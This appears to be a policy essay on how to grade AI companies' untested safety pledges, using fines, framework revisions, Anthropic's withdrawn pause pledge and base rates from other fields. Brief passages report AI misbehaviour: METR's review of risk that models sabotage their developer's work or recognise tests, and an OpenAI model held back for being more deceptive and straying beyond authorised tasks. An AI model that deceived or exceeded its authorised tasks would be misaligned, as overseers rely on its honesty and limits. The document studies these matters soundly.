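A fine of that size would hardly affect the leading companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company took in enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation about every eight minutes. If a pause would cost $1 billion, a company that skipped it would have to pay the maximum fine a thousand times to lose what it had saved.

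The law may still affect companies more than the size of the fine suggests. Executives might dislike an official finding that they broke their own safety rules, and a company's lawyers can object more forcefully to an illegal act than to a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues say only that such penalties may help align companies' conduct with their commitments over time. SB 53 has not been in force long enough to tell whether they do.

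The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a case could be hard to win. An attorney general who sued would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised, and the company itself called the wording ambiguous. Vague wording therefore weakens both the pledge and the legal penalty for breaking it.

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by rewriting it first. SB 53, as enacted, makes this harder to do quietly, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company could still remove a pause pledge on Monday and release the model on Tuesday without violating the pledge.

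Graders should also check whether each pledge appears, in the same words, in the document that the company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy of the time. Breaking a pledge that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore carry no legal penalty.

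### What the EU code adds

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show they comply by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They can rewrite the framework, but the new version must still meet the criteria, and they have to send it to the AI Office with an explanation of the changes.

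Signatories to the code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they can't delete this promise by editing their frameworks. Each company proposes its own standard of acceptability, so it could keep the promise by choosing a lenient one. But it has to justify that standard to a regulator, whereas under SB 53 it writes its own rules and is held accountable mainly for following them.

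Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 percent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, more than the $1 billion cost of the hypothetical pause. However, companies are fined for breaching the Act, and breaking one commitment in a framework would not necessarily breach it. Signing the code is also voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can try to show that it complies in another way.

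### What Anthropic told investors

A company that makes a materially misleading statement when it offers shares risks lawsuits from the people who bought them, so misleading claims are legally riskier in a registration statement than in a blog post. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its registration statement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

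Neither a warning to investors nor Anthropic's legal form is a promise to stop. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors could cite that duty to defend a pause, but they could also continue and say that they had weighed the interests differently.

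Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also describes self-improving AI as the company's core business plan and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, the filing may make a pledge to pause harder to keep, because investors who bought shares on the strength of that plan would have more reason to complain about a pause than about a broken pledge.

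### Safeguards built ahead of need

Readiness is evidence that the company could carry out its promised response today. It is mostly a sunk cost, since the company pays for it before any model meets the trigger.

Pledges seem to lead some companies to prepare earlier. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, reported seeing companies give security more staff and resources after adopting a framework. He suggested that without one, leaders tend to regard security as nice to have but unrelated to their products, and that a framework makes them realise unfinished security could one day hold up the next model. Painter has worked closely with these companies, so he could see this, but METR also devised the policies he was praising.

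Anthropic has the best-documented examples. It described its planned level 3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it first applied them to a model. The plan had four layers, from limits on who could use a model to a rapid response when someone found a new jailbreak. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, but it had evidently begun building the protections before it had to.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a harder goal, which was for its in-house jailbreak testing to match its bug bounty participants by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties run against its biological-weapons filters between April and September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, five weeks before it announced that it had met its acceleration threshold. This is nearly ideal evidence of readiness,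 because the goal had a date and a benchmark and Anthropic finished before the trigger. The main weakness of this evidence is that Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

Meeting other goals reveals less. In April 2026 Anthropic counted its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects as achieved, and replaced it with more detailed goals for the work itself. A launch shows that the company has assigned people to the problem, but not that the weights are any safer.

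Withholding a finished model is a bigger sacrifice than any of this. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts how Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without offering the model to the public. Anthropic judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a broad release and gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders would have a head start. This shows Anthropic can restrict a model it has already paid to build. But restricting access is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, so a grader shouldn't treat it as proof that a company would halt.

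### Security, rehearsals and money

A grader should check whether a company has already reached the level of security it promised. Amazon described its security in the most detail, naming particular encryption standards, and SaferAI gave it 74 percent. But no company proved that its security or deployment safeguards were sufficient for its own thresholds, and the highest score for having outsiders verify security was 25 percent.

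Preparation is particularly important for small companies. Painter recalled being told that a company of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security to meet the proposed requirements. He also noted some debate about whether any company can keep out a determined state. If a pledge requires protection that nobody knows how to build, the company can keep it only by pausing, so the grader should look for readiness to pause instead.

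Few companies offer any sign that they are ready to carry out a pledge. NVIDIA scored 75 percent for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic scored 50 percent for committing, in its 2025 policy, to develop emergency procedures that included pausing training. A grader could ask a company when it last rehearsed a shutdown, how long it took, who gave the order and what went wrong. A company should be able to answer easily if it has held a drill, but would otherwise have to invent the answers.

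Money set aside for a pause would be just as informative. Anthropic's policy mentions sufficient resources but no amount. According to Mowshowitz, the company has $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. If it had to pay that evenly over ten years, or $80 billion a year, its cash would cover about 1.6 years of payments without any revenue. The company could therefore survive a short pause, particularly since it could keep selling its existing models. But the commitments make a long pause far more expensive, because the company would still owe the payments while the products meant to fund them were on hold.

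### How regulators judge banks' untested plans

Since the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators have faced a similar problem in judging how healthy banks would handle failure. Large banks must file resolution plans explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. When Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short that December, they restricted its expansion until it had fixed the problems.

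These regulators had access to private information and the power to penalise a bank for being unprepared, both of which AI scorecards lack. They used these to get better plans. None of those eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether the improvements would work in a crisis.

The nearest thing to a test came from a smaller bank, Silicon Valley Bank. It filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC, under a separate rule, in December 2022 and collapsed three months later. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the government used an emergency exception to protect all depositors, including those with balances above the insured limit. One new plan at one bank doesn't discredit resolution planning, but it suggests that a plan is of limited use if events move faster than its drafters expected. An AI company whose shutdown procedure takes three weeks would have the same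 problem if someone could steal its model weights in one night.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

METR's review of one part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much a reviewer with private evidence can add. That part covers the risk that Anthropic's own models might sabotage its work in ways that later lead to catastrophe. *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument in eight claims. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that hidden and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities could change suddenly as the models grew.

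In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

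A grader with only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly, however carefully they read it. METR attributes the low risk mainly to the models' limited ability to do harm. If that is right, Anthropic's safeguards are still unproven, and they will matter more as the models improve. A finding of low risk is therefore poor evidence of readiness, even when a well-informed reviewer agrees with it.

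Private evidence can't settle what Anthropic's leaders would do if keeping a pledge became expensive. METR could examine monitoring records and test results, but these can't include a decision the leaders haven't made yet. A reviewer could find evidence that a company was preparing to break its word, such as a launch plan that left no time for the promised safeguards, but finding no such plan would be only mildly reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and a review of test results can't show whether that culture would withstand a crisis.

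The timing of Anthropic's reviews limits them further. The company sends the report to outside reviewers after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It asks for comments within 30 days. Reviewers can embarrass the company or persuade it to change course, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

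Two of Anthropic's other rules make the reviews more credible. Its policy requires that reviewers have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may also publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. When Stelling and colleagues graded the 2025 frameworks, all twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so this publication rule goes further than any of them did then. The rule also imposes an installment cost, because Anthropic has to accept the risk of bad publicity again with each review. However, the policy guarantees a full review only when the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Otherwise, unless the Trust asks for a review,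 Anthropic promises only to work towards regular ones.

### Ranking the signals

The table lists the signals from hardest to easiest to fake. The order is a judgement, and a company can make a signal harder to fake by letting outsiders check it.

| Signal | What faking it would take | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished model | Giving up the revenue, which is most of what keeping the pledge would involve | Evidence of conduct, from Mythos Preview |
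| Safeguards and security that outsiders have attacked | Building something that works, or deceiving skilled attackers | Test results, which show ability but not willingness |
| Reviewers with private evidence who are free to publish | Hiding the evidence from them as well | Evidence of effect: METR found weaker monitoring than the public evidence suggested |
| Power to stop a release, held by people with no stake in it | Choosing compliant people, or keeping them uninformed | Argument from other industries |
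| Legal penalties | Rewriting the pledge first, or drafting it vaguely | Argument; the California fine is small |
| Shutdown drills and money set aside | Staging a drill, or spending the money later | Argument, with mixed evidence from banks |
| Safety officers, advisory groups and reporting policies | Creating the post or writing the policy, then ignoring it | Argument; Meta is a warning |
| Warnings to investors and support for a joint pause | Very little, since neither commits the company to stop | Nothing that bears on keeping a pledge |

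The signals near the top mostly show that a company can keep its pledge, while several lower down concern whether anyone could make it do so. A grader needs evidence of both, so a company with excellent security but no one able to overrule its chief executive shouldn't get nearly full marks for the security alone. Company D has tested its filters in front of outsiders, which gives the engineer a better reason to trust it than she has to trust A. She should still ask D who could stop a release that the chief executive wanted, and whether that person would keep their job.

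## What kept, broken and withdrawn pledges say about untested ones

The engineer choosing between employers can also look at how AI companies treated their earlier promises. That record is most useful when an old promise resembles the new one in who made it, how much the company had to give up to keep it, and how easily the company could get out of it. In the most important case so far, the company withdrew its promise before any model had tested it.

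### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't build the required protections in time. When Anthropic announced the new policy, it reported that its staff had built better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons because the old policy required them, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

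Anthropic had also expected that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this hadn't happened. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

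The last problem was that Anthropic thought the higher levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve, though it had managed level 3 alone and at reasonable cost. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

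Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, was franker in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build security against state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

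He also said that declaring a model had crossed one of the pledge's higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but a grader should take this as direct testimony that a pledge that would be very damaging to keep gives a company a motive to find that nothing has triggered it.

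Karnofsky added that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He helped invent these policies and had worked at one of the companies for a year, so his opinion deserves a lot of weight. But he was also defending a decision to drop such a pledge, and his case is stronger if no company would have kept one.

### What the critics replied

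The longest reply to Karnofsky's post came from a commenter who had discussed the policy with many Anthropic employees. The commenter wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens, and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The commenter had warned them that no company could meet the planned security standard against state-backed hackers and that Anthropic would end up changing it, but employees had mostly dismissed the warning.

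Anthropic can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the old versions had an exit clause. GovAI recounts that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But few readers study footnotes, and Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think the promise was binding and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

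Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors were already doing so in 2023, so critics could fairly ask why the company had made the promise at all. Karnofsky answers that he had expected policies like this to lead to regulation and to be easier to revise.

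Researchers at GovAI first reacted badly to the change, then warmed to it. Losing the pledge worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

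Strictly, Anthropic didn't break its pause pledge, because it withdrew the pledge before declaring that any model had met the trigger. That distinction matters less to the engineer than to a lawyer, because she wants to know whether a pledge will still be in force when it is needed. On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold. That threshold derives from the higher of two research thresholds in the old policy, which Karnofsky understood to require a unilateral pause or slowdown once a model crossed that higher threshold. The comparison is inexact, since Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice and relied on a forecast to declare it met. Even so, a grader who gave the pause pledge full marks in 2025 was crediting a pledge that Anthropic withdrew shortly before it would probably have mattered.

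### How other companies revised their pledges

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked each change against the company's own explanation of the revision. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The table gives the main revisions at the five leading companies. The last column counts the commitments whose weakening was clear from the company's explanation alone.

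| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Weakenings clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 5 |
| xAI, three revisions from February 2025 to June 2026 | 42 | 23 | 22 | 0 |

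These counts give every commitment the same weight, so a longer gap between meetings counts as much as a dropped promise to stop. A Claude model also did much of the coding, which raises a small concern about bias in a study of Anthropic and its rivals, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. When Zhu had other models recode a sample, they mostly agreed on whether commitments had weakened but often disagreed on whether the company had fully or only partly announced the change. The last column is therefore less reliable than the third column from the right and those before it.

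When OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework, it listed twelve changes, including an exit clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. The list didn't mention that OpenAI had stopped promising to enable access for outside researchers and governments, or that it now left third-party evaluation to its own discretion. Stelling and colleagues also found that the later version lacked the first version's dedicated workstream for identifying new kinds of risk.

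Google DeepMind's 2025 revision mostly replaced specifics with general terms. The company had promised to update the argument for a model's safety through attack testing and revised threat models, but now wrote that it "may" do so if it considered this necessary. It replaced the three named internal councils that reviewed such matters with an "appropriate governance function". Its research threshold had been progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new text referred only to "historical rates", though the company described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the company's scores because of these changes. The 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but Google DeepMind clearly announced none of the six it weakened.

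Meta changed its rule for models at its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and recorded this in its change log. Zhu counts the change as a weakening, but the new rule also calls for strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack. In March 2025, Meta had replaced the file on its website and deleted the words that applied the framework to models that match the most advanced ones, as well as to those that exceed them. This earlier edit was harder to spot because Meta kept the version number at 1.1.

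xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions. In August 2025 it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it "may" do so. In June 2026 it removed a numerical condition for deployment, which was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. That was a very undemanding limit, but an outsider could have checked it.

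Together, these revisions give a grader reason to expect that a framework's next revision will weaken its existing commitments. They are less informative about pausing, since most of the commitments concern testing, governance and disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated on pausing is more direct evidence.

### Whether an open withdrawal should cost less than a silent one

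In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its protections fell behind its models. In October 2024 it replaced this with a vaguer promise to "act promptly", and let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. In the change log, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was partly true, because the policy still required Anthropic to pause the training of some models until their security was ready. But a reader of the change log would have had no reason to look for a softer pledge.

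The 2026 withdrawal was far more open, and GovAI's analysis makes the best case for treating it leniently. In GovAI's view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge and use the exit clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which GovAI preferred. Karnofsky adds that when a company scraps a pledge at the last moment, others learn that they can do the same as soon as a pledge becomes inconvenient.

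Leniency has a drawback too, because companies will write long explanations if doing so cancels the penalty. Anthropic's explanation, though long, omitted 27 of the 86 changes Zhu counted in the 2026 revision, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the company's basic ones.

A company that withdraws a pledge openly is being honest about it, and should score higher on transparency than one that edits its promises quietly. To judge whether it will keep a different pledge, a grader should look at the reason it gave for the withdrawal. Anthropic's reason was that it shouldn't make a large sacrifice alone while its competitors carry on. That applies to any other promise that would require a large sacrifice from Anthropic alone, so a grader should mark those promises down. It hardly applies to Anthropic's promise to maintain filters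 that it already runs. When a company weakens a pledge silently, a grader can't tell which of its other pledges the same reason would affect, and so has to doubt them all.

Silent changes also deserve a larger deduction because graders miss some of them. If graders catch half, a company that hides a change faces, on average, only half the deduction. The deduction for a hidden change would therefore have to be at least twice the deduction for an announced one to remove the advantage of hiding it. Zhu warns against assuming bad intent, since the people who write change logs may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures than the old ones. A grader can still apply the deduction, because readers are misled either way.

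### Why Anthropic's grade went up

Anthropic scored C+ for its safety framework in the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index and B− in the Summer 2026 edition, the first after it withdrew its pause pledge. The higher score does not by itself show that withdrawing a pause pledge is harmless or beneficial to a company's rating. The reviewers condemned the industry's retreat from such pledges, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its own.

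Changes to the criteria don't explain the rise. The institute added two indicators in 2026, but both concern current harms, and it still judged frameworks on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The panel was not inclined to be lenient with AI companies either, since several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

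But the framework had changed a great deal in other ways. Besides dropping the pause pledge, Anthropic had started to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and had begun working towards outside review. The institute praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits. Reviewers grade against absolute standards and choose their own weights, so they could dislike the withdrawal and still think the new document was better overall.

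The rise may also have been tiny. The institute averages the reviewers' grades on a scale where a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− is worth 2.7. Since it gave Anthropic an overall C+ for an average of 2.66, a company apparently has to reach the full 2.7 to earn a B−. There were seven reviewers in 2026. If just one of them moved from C+ to B−, the average would rise by

(2.7 − 2.3) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.06,

which is enough to turn 2.66 into 2.72 and a C+ into a B−. A different reviewer on the panel could have the same effect. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers who sat on both panels changed their minds.

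We therefore can't tell from the grade how much the reviewers deducted for the withdrawal. The method also gives reviewers who grade the current framework no particular place to record that the company used to promise more. A scorecard could add a line for pledges withdrawn since the last edition, with the reason the company gave, and fix the deduction in advance. Readers would then see the deduction even when improvements elsewhere outweighed it.

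### Pledges that came due

Companies have had to act on only a few of their conditional pledges. In the best-documented case, Anthropic had its level 3 protections in place on time, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Whether they fully met the requirement depends on which version a grader uses, because Anthropic edited the requirement twice that spring.

On 31 March Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". On 14 May, days before it announced the protections, it narrowed the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to stop by excluding all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an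 unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few skilled employees.

That argument is reasonable, and the company could have made it a year earlier. Karnofsky later described confusion inside Anthropic about what the standard required. Some people thought it meant stopping even skilled employees who had authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on outgoing data it had worked hard to build. So the company met the narrower requirement on time but might well have missed the stricter one.

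The filters against misuse are a clearer success, at least as evidence of effort. Karnofsky believes Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. The critic who replied to him thought people could still jailbreak any model in roughly ten hours, a small fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon, but admitted spending only about five hours on the question.

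In October 2024 Anthropic also reported several lapses in keeping its routine promises during its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. It judged that none of this had put safety at much risk, which seems fair. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic was candid about the lapses, but its response also fits a pattern of changing requirements that it finds hard to meet.

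OpenAI's record is harder to judge. It had the promised cybersecurity safeguards ready when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is disputed whether its pledge also required misalignment safeguards. In September 2026, it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development at that level, so a grader would have to find out what protected Astra before its release, since safeguards introduced only at launch would have come too late to meet the pledge.

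On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

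This was a sacrifice, and probably a bigger one than adding a filter. But Jain cited company standards, not a published threshold. OpenAI's framework does require protection against deceptive models in some circumstances, so one of its clauses may have applied. Unless OpenAI identifies the clause, a grader should record the decision as voluntary restraint. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay when its own tests go badly, but weaker evidence of whether it would obey a written rule that its leaders had come to think was mistaken.

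It is too early to judge Anthropic on its acceleration threshold. The company finished one of the relevant goals, on jailbreak testing, before declaring the threshold met, but has had less than a month since then to show progress on the others.

### Why a cheap safeguard predicts little about a pause

The companies in these cases mostly had their safeguards ready, but that doesn't show they would mostly pause as well, because the promises they kept were the easy ones. By Anthropic's account, its level 3 protections were a reasonable burden, and it dropped the pause pledge because the next step looked unreasonable.

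Suppose a company keeps a promise whenever breaking it would cost more, in lost trust, staff and legal trouble, than keeping it would. Outsiders don't know how much a breach would cost. Say they think any figure from zero to $2 billion is equally likely. They would then put the chance that the company keeps a pledge to pause, at a cost of $1 billion, at 50 percent. Now they watch the company keep a promise that costs $20 million. They have learned only that a breach would cost it more than $20 million, so the chance that it would pause becomes

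$1,000 million ÷ ($2,000 million − $20 million) ≈ 50.5 percent.

If the company had kept a promise that cost $500 million, the chance would have risen to 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 67 percent. The figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any company that weighs costs this way. If a company has often added filters, that is good evidence that it will add the next one but almost none about whether it would pause.

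If a company won't spend $20 million to keep one promise, graders shouldn't expect it to spend $1 billion to keep another. They can therefore learn more from seeing a company break an inexpensive promise than from seeing it keep one, provided that it broke the promise to save money and didn't just miss a deadline by three days.

Some companies may be exceptions. A board that sees pausing as a moral duty might pause however much it hurt the company, and careful work on filters could be a sign of such a board. Karnofsky's post is evidence against seeing Anthropic this way, at least for a pause that competitors don't join. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he did not want the company committed to one.

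### How often states and companies keep other promises

With so few cases in AI, a grader may look for a base rate elsewhere. Military alliances are an obvious choice, because an alliance is a conditional pledge to make a large sacrifice. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Ned Sabrosky found that when war came, states fought alongside their allies only about 27 percent of the time. That figure supported a pessimistic view of alliances for years.

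In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell read alliance treaties to see what each state had promised. Many alliances applied only to a particular enemy or region, and some required only neutrality or consultation, so a state that stayed out of a war might have been keeping its promise. Counting only the cases in which a treaty's terms applied, Leeds and her colleagues found that states kept their promises about 75 percent of the time.

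The gap between 27 and 75 percent shows why it matters to check a pledge's trigger before calling the pledge broken, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also suggests. But neither figure applies neatly to an AI company's pledge to pause. A state can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, so the higher figure is a poor guide to promises that demand sacrifice. And when a state abandons an ally, the ally's government has good reason to complain, whereas an AI company that skips a pause may face no such accuser.

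Corporate climate targets are closer in some ways to AI safety pledges, since companies set them voluntarily and suffer little if they miss them. In a 2025 study of 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu found that 88 (8 percent) had missed their targets and 320 (31 percent) had stopped reporting on them. The other 633 met theirs.

The success rate depends heavily on how a grader counts the missing 320 targets. If they are left out, companies met 633 of 721 targets, or 88 percent. If they count as failures, the rate is 633 of 1,041, or 61 percent. Even 61 percent may overestimate how often companies would keep a pledge to pause, because some of the targets were probably easy and the pandemic reduced emissions in 2020. The researchers also found that the stock market did not react significantly when companies missed their targets, and that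 the press hardly noticed. An AI company could conclude that it would face little penalty for quietly dropping a pledge.

### Which promises get tested

Both base rates depend on which promises were tested, and this selection differs between the two kinds of promise. If an attacker believes that a country's allies will fight, it will probably leave that country alone, leaving the allies' promise untested. It attacks where it expects the allies to stay out. The wars on record therefore include too many weak alliances, and the share of promises kept in wartime is probably lower than the share states would have kept if every promise had been tested.

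With AI pledges, the bias probably runs in the opposite direction. No enemy is looking for companies that are bluffing, and the company that made the pledge has a lot of control over whether it is ever tested. If the company sees that a pledge is about to become burdensome, it can remove it, as Anthropic did. So the pledges that remain when a model meets the trigger are disproportionately the ones the company was willing to keep.

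If companies make ten pledges, withdraw four before any model meets the triggers, and keep five of the other six, a grader who looks only at tested pledges will report a success rate of 83 percent. Someone who relied on all ten from the beginning would see only five kept. The engineer is in the same position, because she has to judge a pledge without knowing whether the company will withdraw it before it is tested.

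Some withdrawals aren't failures, because a company may drop a pledge when a better one has replaced it or when the danger turned out to be imaginary. A grader should not count a withdrawn pledge as a failure if the new text would protect the public at least as well in the situation the old one was written for. Anthropic's Risk Reports are useful, but they don't stop a dangerous model, so the company's withdrawn pause pledge still counts as a failure.

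## Calculating a discounted score

A grader who has read Company A's pledge and looked into its record can combine the two judgements by multiplying them:

credit = quality of the pledge × keeping probability.

Both numbers run from 0 to 1. Quality is how much protection the public would get if the company did everything the pledge requires. It is close to 1 for a pledge with a low, checkable trigger and a response that would contain the danger, and 0 for a company that has promised nothing. The keeping probability is the chance that the company would carry out the response if a model met the trigger.

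That chance has to allow for the company withdrawing the pledge before it is tested. In the earlier example, companies kept five of ten pledges, so the chance was 1/2. Counting only the six tested pledges would have given 5/6.

All the figures for Companies A and B below are invented to show the arithmetic, and none is an estimate for a real company.

### Percentages that are not probabilities

A percentage on SaferAI's scale can help a grader judge a pledge's quality, but it doesn't measure the keeping probability. The scale has only seven steps (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100) and measures how detailed and firm the text is. A score of 50 percent means that a framework addresses a criterion moderately well but leaves important gaps. When Stelling and colleagues gave four companies 50 percent for their policies on halting development, they were not estimating that each had an even chance of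 halting.

The study of promises to the White House looks more useful because it concerns what companies did, but its average score of 53 percent isn't the chance that a typical company keeps a promise, let alone an expensive one. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13. A company that complied privately got zero. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, a commitment that the researchers thought was a poor fit for signatories that largely don't develop models.

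### One example under every rule

Suppose a scorecard gives conduct a weight of 0.7 and the untriggered pledge a weight of 0.3. The two companies no longer behave alike. A scores 0.6 on conduct and 0.9 for the quality of its pledge. B scores 0.7 on conduct and has now published a vague pledge of its own, which scores 0.2. If both have the same keeping probability, p, their scores are

A: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × p = 0.42 + 0.27p

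B: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × p = 0.49 + 0.06p.

Face-value credit amounts to setting p at 1, and zero credit to setting it at 0.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.69 | 0.55 | A |
| Zero credit | 0.42 | 0.49 | B |
| Exclusion | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Discounted, p = 1/2 | 0.555 | 0.52 | A |

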